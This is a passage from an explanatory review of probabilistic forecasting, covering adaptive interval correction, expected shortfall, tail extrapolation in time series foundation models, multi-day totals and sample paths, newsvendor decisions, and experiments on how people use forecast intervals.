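For series that change over time, several methods update the correction after each new outcome. Quantile tracking is the simplest. It starts with a margin $q_t$ around the forecast and applies the rule

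$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma\,(\text{miss}_t - \alpha),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is one if the outcome fell outside the interval and zero otherwise. For an 80% interval, a miss widens the margin by $0.8\gamma$ and a hit narrows it by $0.2\gamma$. These steps balance when one outcome in five is a miss, so average coverage tends towards 80% in the long run without exchangeability. Adaptive conformal inference applies the same idea to the level, asking for an interval of more than 80% after a run of misses and less after a run of hits.

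Good average coverage over the long run can still hide long periods of poor coverage. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (Cho and Matteson, 2026) compares these two methods and three others on coverage over short stretches. Two of those three, EnbPI and SPCI, use recent errors. EnbPI combines several models and uses a moving window of their errors, and SPCI trains a random forest to predict the next error's quantiles from the latest errors.

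The fifth method is their own, and it forecasts how variable the errors will be. It first summarises the model's quantiles as a single spread and divides each past error by the spread forecast for that time. If the model's spread is right, these standardised errors $e_t$ always vary by about the same amount. If they do not, a volatility model called GARCH, long used for financial returns, estimates the factor $s_t$ by which the model's spread is currently too small or too large:

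$$s_t^2 = \omega + a\,e_{t-1}^2 + b\,s_{t-1}^2.$$

The method multiplies the next interval's width by this factor and estimates the shape of the error distribution separately. The $a$ term widens the next interval after a large error, and the $b$ term makes the widening fade gradually.

Unlike quantile tracking, the volatility method responds to the size of a miss. In the demand example, suppose the margin is 25.6 units and demand misses the forecast by 60. With $\omega = 0.1$, $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, the volatility method raises the next day's margin to 41.3. Quantile tracking, with the step size Cho and Matteson used, raises it to 26.3, and would do the same if demand had fallen outside the interval by only one unit. If the standard deviation of demand rose permanently from 20 to 30, quantile tracking at that step size would need about two months of daily forecasts to make half the needed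 increase in the margin. Larger steps would speed up the adjustment but make the intervals fluctuate more in quiet periods.

Cho and Matteson applied the methods to 80% intervals from three foundation models, Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM. The series were bicycle rentals in Washington, the flow of the Colorado River, electricity demand in New York State and nitrogen dioxide levels in Pasadena. They measured coverage in every run of 100 consecutive forecasts and calculated its root-mean-square difference from 80%. The table shows their results averaged over the twelve combinations of model and series, for forecasts one to four steps ahead. Median interval widths are shown relative to those of the uncorrected forecasts.

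| Method | Overall coverage | Typical local error (points) | Change in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.0% | 8.7 | – |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 79.6% | 15.3 | +22% |
| Quantile tracking | 79.3% | 12.6 | +27% |
| EnbPI | 76.7% | 16.8 | +18% |
| SPCI | 76.5% | 14.6 | +14% |
| Volatility correction | 80.3% | 5.7 | +4% |

Adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking brought overall coverage close to 80%, as expected from their theory. But all four older methods, including these two, widened the intervals and made local coverage worse than it was without any correction. A user who checked only overall coverage would have missed the worse local coverage of these two methods.

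Chance can explain most of the 5.7-point local error that remains after the volatility correction at these short horizons. Even perfect 80% intervals would have a typical local error of 4 points, the standard deviation of coverage in 100 independent forecasts.

It widens intervals only slightly on average because it narrows some and widens others. For the Colorado River, it made TimesFM's intervals 13% narrower and improved their local coverage. For New York's electricity demand, it made the model's intervals 19% wider and raised their overall coverage from 72% to 79%. Quantile tracking also reached 79%, but with intervals 46% wider than the originals.

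The volatility correction's advantage shrinks at longer horizons. At nine to sixteen steps ahead, its local error averaged 9.1 points, against 12.0 without correction, and for nitrogen dioxide it was slightly worse than no correction with two of the three models. For bicycle rentals at those horizons, the correction made the intervals 9% to 18% wider, and they covered about 85% of outcomes, more than their stated coverage. Cho and Matteson attribute the decline to the volatility forecast, which returns to its long-run average after a few steps. For 95% intervals, the correction still performed best at short horizons, but on the river data adaptive conformal inference became competitive at longer ones.

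The comparison covers only four series, and Cho and Matteson designed the volatility correction that performed best. The correction also selects its volatility model by checking coverage on past data, while the two simple updating methods used fixed step sizes. But other step sizes did not bring their results consistently close to those of the correction. If its model of the errors is wrong, the correction has no guarantee like that of conformal prediction, so users still have to check its coverage on new data.

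## Questions that a list of quantiles cannot answer

Suppose a forecast passes all these tests, and its nine quantiles of tomorrow's demand, from 0.1 to 0.9, are exactly right. They still aren't enough to answer some ordinary questions, such as how bad the worst days will be or how much stock a whole week needs.

### How bad the worst tenth is

A shop that stocks 125.6 units, the 0.9 quantile, will run out on one day in ten. The quantile does not show how many customers will go without on such a day. Suppose demand for one product follows a normal distribution. Demand for a second product follows the same curve up to 125.6 units, but on one day in ten a builder places a bulk order, and demand exceeds 125.6 by an amount that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 units.

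| | Bell curve | Bulk orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles | 74.4, 100, 125.6 | 74.4, 100, 125.6 |
| 0.99 quantile | 146.5 | 217.7 |
| Average demand on the highest tenth of days | 135.1 | 165.6 |
| Average demand on all days | 100 | 103 |

On days when the shop runs out, it is short by an average of 9.5 units of the first product and 40 of the second. Both products have the same nine listed quantiles, so no calculation based on those quantiles alone could reveal the difference. They don't determine average demand either.

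The average outcome beyond a quantile is called the expected shortfall. For high demand it is

$$\text{ES}_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 q_u\,du,$$

the average of all the quantiles above level τ. In finance the bad outcomes are usually low returns, so the average runs over the quantiles below τ instead.

In *Expected Shortfall Factor Models*, Hou, Kong and colleagues (2026) looked for movements that many Chinese stocks shared between 2000 and 2023 in their low quantiles and in their expected shortfalls. The two kinds of movement were only weakly related, and the shared movements in quantiles reacted less strongly to the most severe losses, such as those in the 2015 crash, so an investor who watched only the quantiles would have missed part of the danger.

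Bank regulators have changed their rules for a similar reason. According to *Revised market risk framework*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, banks that use their own risk models must now measure expected shortfall under stress instead of value at risk, which is a quantile.

Expected shortfall is harder to score than a quantile. The pinball loss has its lowest expected value at the true quantile, but no error measure does the same for expected shortfall alone. For example, expected shortfall at level 0.5 is the average of the highest half of outcomes. Suppose one product sells exactly 2 units every day, and another sells 4 units on one day in four and nothing on the other days. The highest half averages 2 for both products, so a suitable error measure would have its lowest expected value at a forecast of 2 for each. It would then also be lowest at 2 for a record that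 mixes the two equally, because the average error on the mixture is the average of the two errors. But the highest half of the mixed record averages 2.5, so 2 would be the wrong forecast.

A forecaster can avoid this problem by reporting the expected shortfall along with the quantile. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015) explains that some error measures are lowest when both numbers are right, and proposes using these measures in Diebold–Mariano tests to compare forecasters. *A Joint Quantile and Expected Shortfall Regression Framework* (2017) uses such measures to model both numbers as functions of the inputs, as quantile regression does for the quantile alone.

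### Asking for a level the model does not have

A user may not notice that a quantile level lies outside the model's range, because the software may return a number anyway. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from its own time series foundation model, t0-alpha, which forecasts five quantiles, at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. If a user asks the released software for the 0.99 quantile, it returns the 0.9 quantile.

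On GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks, 89.3% of outcomes fell below the supposed 0.99 quantile, and 10.9% fell below the supposed 0.01 quantile. A shop that stocked to that 0.99 quantile, expecting to run out on one day in a hundred, would run out on about 11 days in a hundred.

Meyer and colleagues tested a fix that needs no retraining. It assumes that the probability of exceeding a value shrinks by the same factor with each further unit, and fits this exponential curve through the two outermost quantiles on each side. For the upper tail, that gives

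$$q_\tau = q_{0.9} + (q_{0.9} - q_{0.75})\,\frac{\ln\big(0.1/(1-\tau)\big)}{\ln(0.25/0.1)}.$$

The fix raised coverage at 0.99 to 98.4% and lowered it at 0.01 to 1.6%. It also roughly halved the pinball loss at both levels.

The formula still gives 156.1 as the 0.99 quantile for both products above, because both have a 0.75 quantile of 113.5 and a 0.9 quantile of 125.6. Demand stays below 156.1 on 99.7% of days for the product with bell-curve demand and on 95.3% for the product with bulk orders. Good coverage over 97 tasks shows that exponential tails are a reasonable guess for many series, but a particular series may have a much heavier tail.

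Other models handle extreme levels differently. Chronos-2 learns 21 levels, including 0.01 and 0.99. Toto draws 256 random values from a fitted probability curve and sorts them. TiRex learns nine levels, and its software returns the nearest one for anything beyond them. Meyer and colleagues compared the models on twelve of the tasks:

| Model | Coverage at 0.01 | Coverage at 0.99 | Coverage of the 80% interval |
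|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, as released | 9.1% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| t0-alpha, exponential tails | 0.8% | 97.6% | 79.8% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.9% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| TiRex | 9.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% |
| Toto | 1.3% | 97.6% | 78.3% |

Chronos-2 has the best coverage at the two extreme levels but the worst at the levels between them, so good coverage in one part of the distribution doesn't guarantee it in another. Toto's tails are also good, but sampling took about two hours on these twelve tasks, whereas the exponential formula takes almost no time.

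Within its listed quantile levels, t0-alpha was close to calibrated on average. Over all 97 tasks, its 80% intervals covered 78.4% of outcomes and its 50% intervals covered 47.8%. In a separate test that the company Macrocosm ran for the same paper on hourly electricity prices in Texas, the 80% intervals covered only 74% of prices and missed the most extreme spikes.

The later t0-beta learns 21 quantile levels from 0.01 to 0.99, so a user can get an extreme quantile from it directly, as with *Aurora-X*. Checking whether that quantile is accurate still takes a long record of outcomes.

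### Between the listed levels

Users often start with a threshold instead of a probability. Suppose the shop already has 120 units and wants to know how likely it is to run out. The 0.8 quantile is 116.8 and the 0.9 quantile is 125.6, so the probability must be between 10% and 20%, whatever the shape of the distribution. Drawing a straight line between the two quantiles gives 16.4%, which is close to the true figure of 15.9%. With only the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles, the same method would have given 18.8%.

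The results for t0-alpha suggest that linear interpolation between quantiles usually does little harm. The model learned five quantile levels, and its software interpolates to estimate others, such as 0.2 and 0.6. Meyer and colleagues found that, over all tasks, coverage was off by at most 1.1 percentage points at the interpolated levels and by up to 1.3 points at the learned ones.

Interpolation works less well in the other direction, when the user wants a value for a given probability and the outcomes form separate clusters. Suppose demand is around 100 units on 85% of days and around 300 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. The 0.8 quantile is 131 and the 0.9 quantile is 291. A straight line between them puts the 0.84 quantile at 195, but the true value is 145. Stocking the extra 50 units would only reduce the share of days on which the shop runs out from 16% to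 15%. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives distributions with several peaks, like this one, as an example of what a short list of quantiles describes poorly.

Interpolating between two neighbouring quantiles is fairly safe if their levels are close together and the outcomes between them are spread evenly. A large gap between the two quantiles suggests that the outcomes may be spread unevenly.

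### Totals over several days

A shop that receives a delivery every second day needs a quantile of the two-day total. Adding the two daily 0.9 quantiles gives 251 units. But if demand on the two days is independent, the total follows a bell curve with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2+20^2} = 28.3$, and its 0.9 quantile is 236. This is lower than 251 because a day of high demand is often paired with a day of ordinary or low demand. A shop that stocked 251 units would run out in 3.5% of delivery periods instead of 10%.

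The error grows with the number of days. For seven independent days, the daily 0.9 quantiles add up to 879, but the 0.9 quantile of the total is 768. The week's demand would exceed 879 in about one week in 3,000.

Dependence between the days changes the answer. If demand on both days follows a joint bell curve, the two-day total has these quantiles:

| Correlation between the days | 0.9 quantile of the total |
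|---|---|
| −0.5 | 225.6 |
| 0 | 236.2 |
| 0.5 | 244.4 |
| 1 | 251.3 |

The daily quantiles are 125.6 in every row, so you can't tell from them which row applies. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that distributions for each separate day do not determine probabilities that depend on several days together. In one example, a risk manager wants to know how likely a portfolio is to lose more than 5% over five days.

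Adding daily quantiles can also underestimate the same quantile of the total. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a day, with an 8% chance each day of an extra order for 200 units. The 0.9 quantile for each day is 100, so the sum for two days is 200. But if the days are independent, there is a 15% chance of at least one extra order, so the 0.9 quantile of the two-day total is 400.

Unlike daily quantiles, daily expected shortfalls can be added to give an upper limit on the expected shortfall of the total, without any knowledge of how the days depend on each other. This works because, as Hou and colleagues note, the expected shortfall of a total is never worse than the sum of the separate ones. The limit may be much too high, though. In the last example, the expected shortfall is 260 for each day, which adds up to 520, but only 413 for the total.

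Even medians don't sum to the median of the total if the distribution is lopsided. The repair job from an earlier section has a median of 100 minutes but a mean of 108, because a few jobs take very long. A workshop that plans 2,000 minutes for twenty independent jobs of this kind will overrun nearly four times in five.

### Whole weeks

If the days are independent, a band drawn through seven daily 80% intervals contains the whole week with probability $0.8^7$, or 21%, although it can look like an 80% band for the week. The next table compares independent days with days in lockstep, where demand stays at the same quantile level all week.

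| Event over seven days | Independent days | Days in lockstep |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is inside every 80% interval | 21% | 80% |
| Demand exceeds the 0.9 quantile at least once | 52% | 10% |
| Demand exceeds the 0.9 quantile every day | 1 in 10 million | 10% |

The last row shows why a line through the daily 0.9 quantiles is not a sensible "bad case" for the week: demand almost never stays that high throughout unless the days move closely together. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that a line through the medians is smoother than any real series, because the ups and downs of possible futures cancel out when each day is summarized by its median.

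The joined line can also be far too low. Suppose an outbreak will bring 1,000 cases in one week and 100 in every other week, and any of the next twenty weeks is equally likely to be the peak. Each week has a 5% chance of being the peak, so the 0.9 quantile is 100 in every week. A hospital that treats the line joining these quantiles as a forecast of the whole outbreak will see no peak, although one is certain. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (2020) describes this problem.

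The band has to be wider to contain the whole week. If the seven days are independent, each daily interval needs 96.9% coverage for a joint coverage of 80%, so the band extends 43 units either side of the median instead of 25.6. If nothing is known about the dependence, the forecaster can divide the permitted 20% of misses by seven and use daily intervals with 97.1% coverage. The band then extends 44 units either side and contains the whole week at least 80% of the time, however the days are related. Both bands need quantiles beyond 0.98, which a list that ends at 0.9 doesn't contain.

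### Sample paths

Many of these questions are easy to answer if the forecast is a set of sample paths, each a complete possible future drawn at random. The user can find the 0.9 quantile of the weekly total by adding up each path and taking the 0.9 quantile of the totals. The share of paths that cross a threshold gives the probability of crossing it, and the days on which they first cross it give the timing. For a joint band, Perez-Diaz and colleagues find each path's largest deviation from the centre, relative to the usual spread on that day, and make the band just wide enough to contain the required share of paths.

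Most recent foundation models output quantiles for each step instead, partly because sampling takes longer. Feeding random draws back into such a model one step at a time also produces paths, but it is slow, and early errors affect everything that follows. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, build paths from the quantiles of a single forecast:

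1. Estimate from the series' history the correlation $r$ between one day's value and the next.
2. Draw a random number for each future day from a standard bell curve, with a correlation of $r^k$ between days that are $k$ days apart.
3. Convert each number into a quantile level, so that 0 becomes 0.5 and 1.28 becomes 0.9.
4. Look up the forecast quantile at that level for that day.

The method keeps each day's distribution and adds an assumption about how the days move together. With $r = 0.5$, the 0.9 quantile of the weekly total in the demand example is 806, between the 768 for independent days and the 879 for days in lockstep. The method also needs values between and beyond the listed levels, so it uses the same interpolation and exponential tails as before. On one set of daily series, Baron and colleagues' method was 4 to 100 times as fast as drawing one step at a time, depending on the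 model, and its paths were generally of similar or better quality.

Yao and colleagues tested how much the dependence matters. They developed PathFM, a model that generates whole paths, and took 128 paths for each forecast. They then reassigned each day's values among the paths, which left all the daily quantiles unchanged. Their path score is the average reduction in error compared with repeating the last season's values. It combines six measures, including errors in the total, the maximum and the time of first crossing a threshold.

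| How the values form paths | Path score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| PathFM's own paths | 0.552 |
| Correlation estimated from history | 0.532 |
| Independent days | 0.467 |

Comparing daily quantiles could not have detected these differences. Most of the gain over independence comes from the simple historical correlation. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, found something similar with three other models on 14 tasks. Simple historical dependence reduced error by about 22% on a measure of how values vary together over time, and by about 5% on a measure of how different series vary together. It improved a broader score of the whole forecast by only about 2.5%.

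Choi and colleagues caution that past dependence may not last. Demand at neighbouring shops may be nearly unrelated in ordinary weeks but rise at all of them before a hurricane. A correlation estimated from ordinary weeks would then understate the risk of very high total demand.

Sample paths have errors too. PathFM's 90% intervals covered 86.5% of outcomes, even with 512 paths. Its path score was not significantly better than that of TimesFM-3 with historical correlations added, except in some tests with shorter histories. A forecast with only 32 paths also contains almost no information about an event that happens in one of a hundred futures.

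### What happens if the user changes something

Sample paths and quantiles both describe what tends to happen under conditions like those in the historical data. A manager considering a change to those conditions needs to know its effect, which a forecast may not include even if it is correct at every quantile level.

Suppose a promotion always adds 10 units to demand, and the shop has only held promotions just before holidays, when median demand would have been 140 without one. On other days the median is 100. A model whose inputs include promotions but not holidays correctly predicts a 0.9 quantile of 175.6 with a promotion and 125.6 without. The manager may conclude that promotions add 50 units. If she holds one on an ordinary Tuesday and stocks 175.6 units, she will have 40 more than the true 0.9 quantile of 135.6.

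The model's quantiles were calibrated as long as the shop ran promotions before every holiday and at no other time. Adding holidays as an input wouldn't by itself separate the effect of a promotion from the effect of a coming holiday, because the two always occurred together in the record. The manager could hold promotions on randomly chosen days and compare them with the other days.

Information about planned actions can improve a forecast without showing what the actions do. When Meyer and colleagues gave t0-alpha the planned promotions, holidays and opening days of Rossmann drugstores, its loss on daily sales fell by 43%, but that doesn't show how much sales would change under a different plan. The growth-at-risk regressions have the same limit. Tight financial conditions often come before weak growth, but a central bank can't infer from the slope how much the 0.05 quantile would rise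 if it eased those conditions.

The user's past decisions can also affect the recorded outcomes. If a shop has always stocked 110 units, its recorded sales never exceed 110, even though demand exceeds 110 on 31% of days. A model trained on those sales will give 110 as the 0.9 quantile, and new sales will seem to confirm it as long as the shop keeps stocking 110.

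## Choosing an action from a quantile forecast

The number of units a shop should order for tomorrow depends on its demand forecast and on the costs of ordering too many or too few. If turning a customer away costs far more than throwing a unit out, the shop should order more than the median forecast.

### The newsvendor rule

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who buys newspapers in the morning and cannot return the unsold ones. Let $c_u$ be the cost of each unit that customers wanted and the shop did not have, and let $c_o$ be the cost of each unit left over. If the shop orders $q$ units and demand is $y$, its cost is a multiple of the pinball loss:

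$$\text{cost} = (c_u+c_o)\,\rho_\tau(y-q), \quad\text{with}\quad \tau = \frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}.$$

The τ quantile minimizes the expected pinball loss, so it is the best order quantity. *A Conformal Approach to Feature-based Newsvendor under Model Misspecification* (2024) calls it the critical quantile.

The best level thus depends on $c_u$ and $c_o$, and the median is the best order only when they are equal. A bakery that makes a loaf for 1 and sells it for 10 loses 9 on each loaf it is short and 1 on each it fails to sell, so it should order the 0.9 quantile. A florist who buys a bunch for 6, sells it for 10 and throws away the rest loses 4 on each bunch she is short and 6 on each left over. She should order the 0.4 quantile, which is below the median and equals 94.9 in the demand example. If the grower buys leftovers back for 5, she loses only 1 on each, and the best order rises to the 0.8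 quantile, 116.8.

The next table gives the bakery's average results for three orders when demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The narrow forecaster assumed a standard deviation of 10.

| Order | Missing units per day | Leftover units per day | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125.6 (true 0.9 quantile) | 0.9 | 26.6 | 35.1 |
| 112.8 (the narrow forecaster's 0.9 quantile) | 3.2 | 16.0 | 44.4 |
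| 100 (median) | 8.0 | 8.0 | 79.8 |

The narrow forecaster's mistake costs the bakery 9.3 a day, and the bakery runs out on 26% of days instead of 10%. But the bakery should still order more than the median, and ordering 112.8 achieves about four fifths of the saving that the true quantile offers over the median.

A rough estimate of the costs is usually good enough too. Shops rarely know what a disappointed customer costs them in future sales. Suppose a missing loaf really costs the bakery 9. If the bakery estimates 4, it will order 116.8 loaves and pay 39.2 a day. If it estimates 19, it will order 132.9 loaves and pay 37.1 a day.

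### When the median does better

When costs are as unequal as the bakery's, almost any order above the median is better than the median itself. Every order between 100 and about 180 costs less than the median order's 79.8.

Ordering a badly forecast quantile can cost more than ordering the median when the two costs are closer together. If a missing unit costs 3 and a leftover unit costs 2, the best order is the 0.6 quantile, 105.1, which costs 38.6 on average. Ordering the median costs 39.9. A forecaster who takes the standard deviation to be 60 instead of 20 puts the 0.6 quantile at 115.2, and ordering that amount costs 43.3, which is 3.4 more than ordering the median.

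The break-even point here is a forecast spread about twice as wide as it should be. Real forecasts can be that wide, as the ARIMA baseline's were on simulated noise in the test by Adler and colleagues. When the costs are nearly equal, even a perfect quantile saves only 1.3 a day, so a small error can cancel the saving.

Correct average coverage does not guarantee the lowest cost either. In the example with calm and stormy days, ordering the constant forecaster's 125.8 units every day would cost the bakery 42.1 a day, compared with 35.1 for the correct quantiles. *A Conformal Approach to Feature-based Newsvendor under Model Misspecification* (2024) makes the related point that conformal prediction usually produces an interval for demand, but a shop needs an accurate critical quantile that works well for every set of inputs. The proposed method therefore corrects the errors of the predicted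 quantile itself, which can come from any model.

### Which decisions fit the rule

The rule also holds for some costs that aren't proportional to the number of units. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) reviews a wider class with the same solution, in which the cost is the difference between $g(q)$ and $g(y)$, for any increasing function $g$, multiplied by a weight that can differ between shortages and surpluses. For example, if $g$ is the square root, being 21 units short with an order of 100 and demand of 121 costs as much as being 23 short with an order of 121 and demand of 144. If shortages weigh nine times as much as surpluses, the best order is still the 0.9 quantile, because an increasing function doesn't change which outcomes lie below the order. Conversely, any cost for which a quantile is always the best choice must belong to this class.

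A quantile forecast can also guide many yes-or-no precautions. Suppose salting the roads costs a town 1,000 and prevents 10,000 in accident costs if there is a freeze. Salting pays if the probability of a freeze is above 10%, that is, if the 0.1 quantile of the night's lowest temperature is below freezing. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes evacuation in the same terms, as a choice between a certain cost and a possible loss.

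### Capacity limits

If the shelf for a single product holds only 110 units, the bakery should fill it, because each extra unit up to 125.6 lowers the average cost. When two products share a shelf, the level for each depends on the other. Suppose both have the demand of the example, and a leftover unit of either costs 1. A missing unit costs 9 for one product and 4 for the other. The rule gives orders of 125.6 and 116.8, a total of 242, but the shelf holds only 220.

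The last unit of shelf space should be worth the same whichever product fills it. This happens at orders of 116.1 and 103.9, which are the 0.79 and 0.58 quantiles. Neither quantile level can be calculated from one product's costs alone, so the shop would have to guess these orders if its forecast supplier gave it only the 0.9 quantile for the first product and the 0.8 quantile for the second.

Statnett, Norway's grid operator, has to keep power flows below the capacity of its lines. Its software turns an interval for the flow through an undersea cable into several scenarios, then looks for an action that will probably prevent overloads in all of them. When Statnett compared ways of producing these intervals on about 58 days of data, intervals with a constant margin around the best guess contained the actual flow 80% of the time, as intended. But they often included flows that the cable could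 not carry at that moment, which could lead the software to act to prevent overloads that could not happen. With a margin that varied with the inputs, the intervals contained the actual flow 78% of the time, and the margin averaged 155 megawatts instead of 175.

### Ruinous losses and linked decisions

The newsvendor rule minimises the average cost over many days, and it gives the same order regardless of how demand is distributed beyond the chosen quantile. With costs of 9 and 1, the best order is 125.6 for both the product with bell-curve demand and the one with occasional bulk orders, although the average cost is 35.1 for the first and 62.6 for the second.

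That is acceptable if the shop can absorb the bad days. But a shortage of more than 60 units might lose the contract that keeps the shop in business. Such a shortage would happen about once in 100,000 days if demand follows the bell curve, and about once in 45 days if it includes the bulk orders. To choose how much to stock in this case, the shop needs information about the tail, such as the expected shortfall or the probability of a shortage above 60 units.

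The rule also treats each order as separate. If unsold units can still be sold tomorrow, a leftover unit costs only its storage, and today's order affects how much the shop needs to buy tomorrow. Orders placed several periods ahead are also linked, because the shop may change them when the forecast changes.

*Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) compared a newsvendor's profits over 10,000 periods using forecasts that stayed fairly stable as each period approached and forecasts that did not. One strategy used the median for orders placed two and three periods ahead, to avoid committing to too much stock, and the profit-maximising quantile only for the final order. The newsvendor earned more with the stable forecasts at both high and low profit margins, except when they delayed every order until the last moment and paid a higher price per unit. A newsvendor who waits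 uses only one forecast for each period, so they have little to gain from stability.

Sometimes the action changes the outcome, as the promotion did in an earlier example. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) calls such decisions counterfactual and notes that the usual theory of prediction sets assumes the action does not affect the outcome.

### Telling the forecaster what to forecast

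A manager who asks for "your best estimate" has not said which costs matter. Take the repair job from an earlier section, with a median duration of 100 minutes and occasional long delays. The best single forecast depends on how the manager will judge it:

| Aim | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Lowest average squared error | 108 minutes (the mean) |
| Lowest average absolute error | 100 minutes (the median) |
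| Lowest average percentage error | 85 minutes |
| Lowest cost, if a minute too few costs nine times as much as a minute too many | 167 minutes (the 0.9 quantile) |

All four numbers come from the same distribution, and a forecaster who knows it perfectly could report any of them. Gneiting argues that requesting a point forecast without specifying either the target or the error measure in advance is "not a meaningful endeavor". Ziegel likewise says that the request for a "best" point prediction is usually not well defined. A user who does not want to name a target can disclose the error measure in advance, so that the forecaster can find the best number for it.

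Percentage error rewards low forecasts because it divides each error by the outcome, so a miss counts for more when the outcome is small. For the repair jobs, a forecast of 85 minutes minimises this measure, but about two thirds of jobs take longer. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, the best strategy under percentage error was to forecast a number barely above zero every day. Yet in three surveys of businesses that he cites, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used it. A company that bases its forecasters' pay on percentage error may encourage them to understate demand.

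Competitions raise the same issue. Gneiting recommends that organisers who use several measures let entrants submit a different forecast for each one.

When nobody has told the forecaster what to report, users can try to infer from past forecasts and outcomes which quantile or similar summary the forecasts represent. Schmidt, Katzfuß and Gneiting developed tests for this in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*. They found signs that forecasts of economic growth and rainfall overstate the outcome when extreme events seem likely.

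A list of quantiles is a poor substitute for the mean, which a user needs, for example, to budget for the total cost of many jobs. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (2026) studies how to combine several experts' intervals into one forecast with a low squared error. According to the paper, the intervals may contain too little information for the combined forecast to beat even the best constant forecast.

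The user should also request the ends of an interval by quantile level. *Relaxed Quantile Regression* (Pouplin, Jeffares et al., 2024) trains a model to produce an interval with a chosen coverage without fixing the levels of its ends, which allows narrower intervals when outcomes are lopsided. For the repair job, the narrowest 80% interval runs from 49 to 148 minutes, while the usual one, between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, runs from 60 to 167. A user who only wants a range may prefer the narrower interval. But its upper end is the 0.84 quantile, so a planner who took it for the 0.9 quantile would overrun on 16% of jobs instead of 10%.

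### Do people decide better when they see a spread?

The calculations so far assume that the user applies the right rule, but in practice people often look at an interval and pick a number. The Met Office, the British weather service, argues in *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* that showing the range of uncertainty could help the public make better decisions. Experiments support this claim for some tasks and contradict it for others.

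Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, asked participants to set production levels to meet the following week's demand for a series of products. Each missing unit cost either twice or half as much as each surplus unit. Participants received a single-number forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval. The intervals did not improve their decisions, and people who saw them adjusted less appropriately to the unequal costs than people who saw only a single number.

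The demand example suggests why an interval might help so little in this task. If each missing unit costs 2 and each surplus unit costs 1, the best order is the 0.67 quantile of demand.

| Order | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 100 (median) | 23.9 |
| 108.6 (0.67 quantile, the best order) | 21.8 |
| 113.5 (top of the 50% interval) | 22.4 |
| 139.2 (top of the 95% interval) | 39.8 |

Neither interval shows the best order, and even the best order costs only 9% less than ordering the median. The top of the 95% interval is a correct quantile, but ordering it is much worse than ordering the median because the costs make a different quantile level optimal. Goodwin and colleagues propose a simple heuristic for using intervals and found that applying it to 85% intervals would lead to nearly optimal decisions. This finding does not show how people use the intervals without help.

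In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal gave some participants only past demand and others past demand plus optimistic and pessimistic scenarios for the coming period. The participants who received scenarios made production decisions that were further from the optimum.

Weather experiments gave more encouraging results. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) reports three experiments in which people estimated temperatures and decided whether to take precautions. Those who saw intervals were more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts than those who saw a single temperature. They also expected a narrower range of outcomes. Evidently, people who saw only a single temperature knew the forecast was uncertain but overestimated how uncertain it was.

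According to *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), which reviews this and later research, the 80% intervals helped people decide whether to issue a freeze warning because they could see whether the freezing point was inside the interval. A production planner has no such threshold and must work out a quantile level from the costs, then find the matching value. This difference may explain much of the disagreement, though no single experiment here tested both tasks.

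### How the display affects decisions

People can also misread what an interval represents. When the weather experiments showed the 80% interval as a bracket, 36% of participants took its upper end for the daytime high and its lower end for the nighttime low, even though a key explained the symbols. The researchers tried broken lines, blurred ends and a key inside the picture, but the error remained about as common. When participants got the same information in words and numbers, 94% identified the forecast temperatures correctly. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* reports that the misreading led to worse decisions, although participants did equally well overall with the bracket and the text.

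Quantile regression is often said to give intervals that are simple and easily interpreted, and Pouplin and colleagues cite both the weather and the production experiments in support. But participants in the weather experiments often misread the intervals, and the intervals did not improve decisions in the production experiments.

Displays that showed more of the distribution led to better decisions in an experiment about catching a bus. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) analysed the choices of 408 online workers, who each decided up to 40 times when to arrive at a bus stop. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for each extra minute at home and 14 for each minute with friends at brunch, and lost 14 for each minute waiting at the stop. The coins counted towards a cash bonus, and participants saw the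 result of every decision.

Each participant saw one type of display. A quantile dotplot places 50 dots along a timeline at evenly spaced quantiles, so each dot stands for a 2% chance. Someone who will accept a 10% risk of missing the bus can count five dots from the left and arrive at that time. By the last trial, people with this display made choices worth 97% of the best possible average payoff. That was 5 percentage points higher than for people who saw only a single arrival time (95% confidence interval, 2 to 8 points). Their decisions were also more consistent. People who saw curves of cumulative probability, which show the chance at each moment that the bus has not yet come, did nearly as well.

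Less detailed displays had mixed results. A sentence giving the time after which the bus had an 85% chance of arriving was hardly better than no uncertainty information, while versions with 60% or 99% worked nearly as well as the better displays. The middle level oddly did worst, so chance or the particular payoffs may partly explain these differences. Interval plots, which marked the central 50% and 95% ranges, still left many people at risk of poor decisions in the final trials. This is consistent with the production experiment, because a fixed interval shows only a few levels, and the costs may require a different one.

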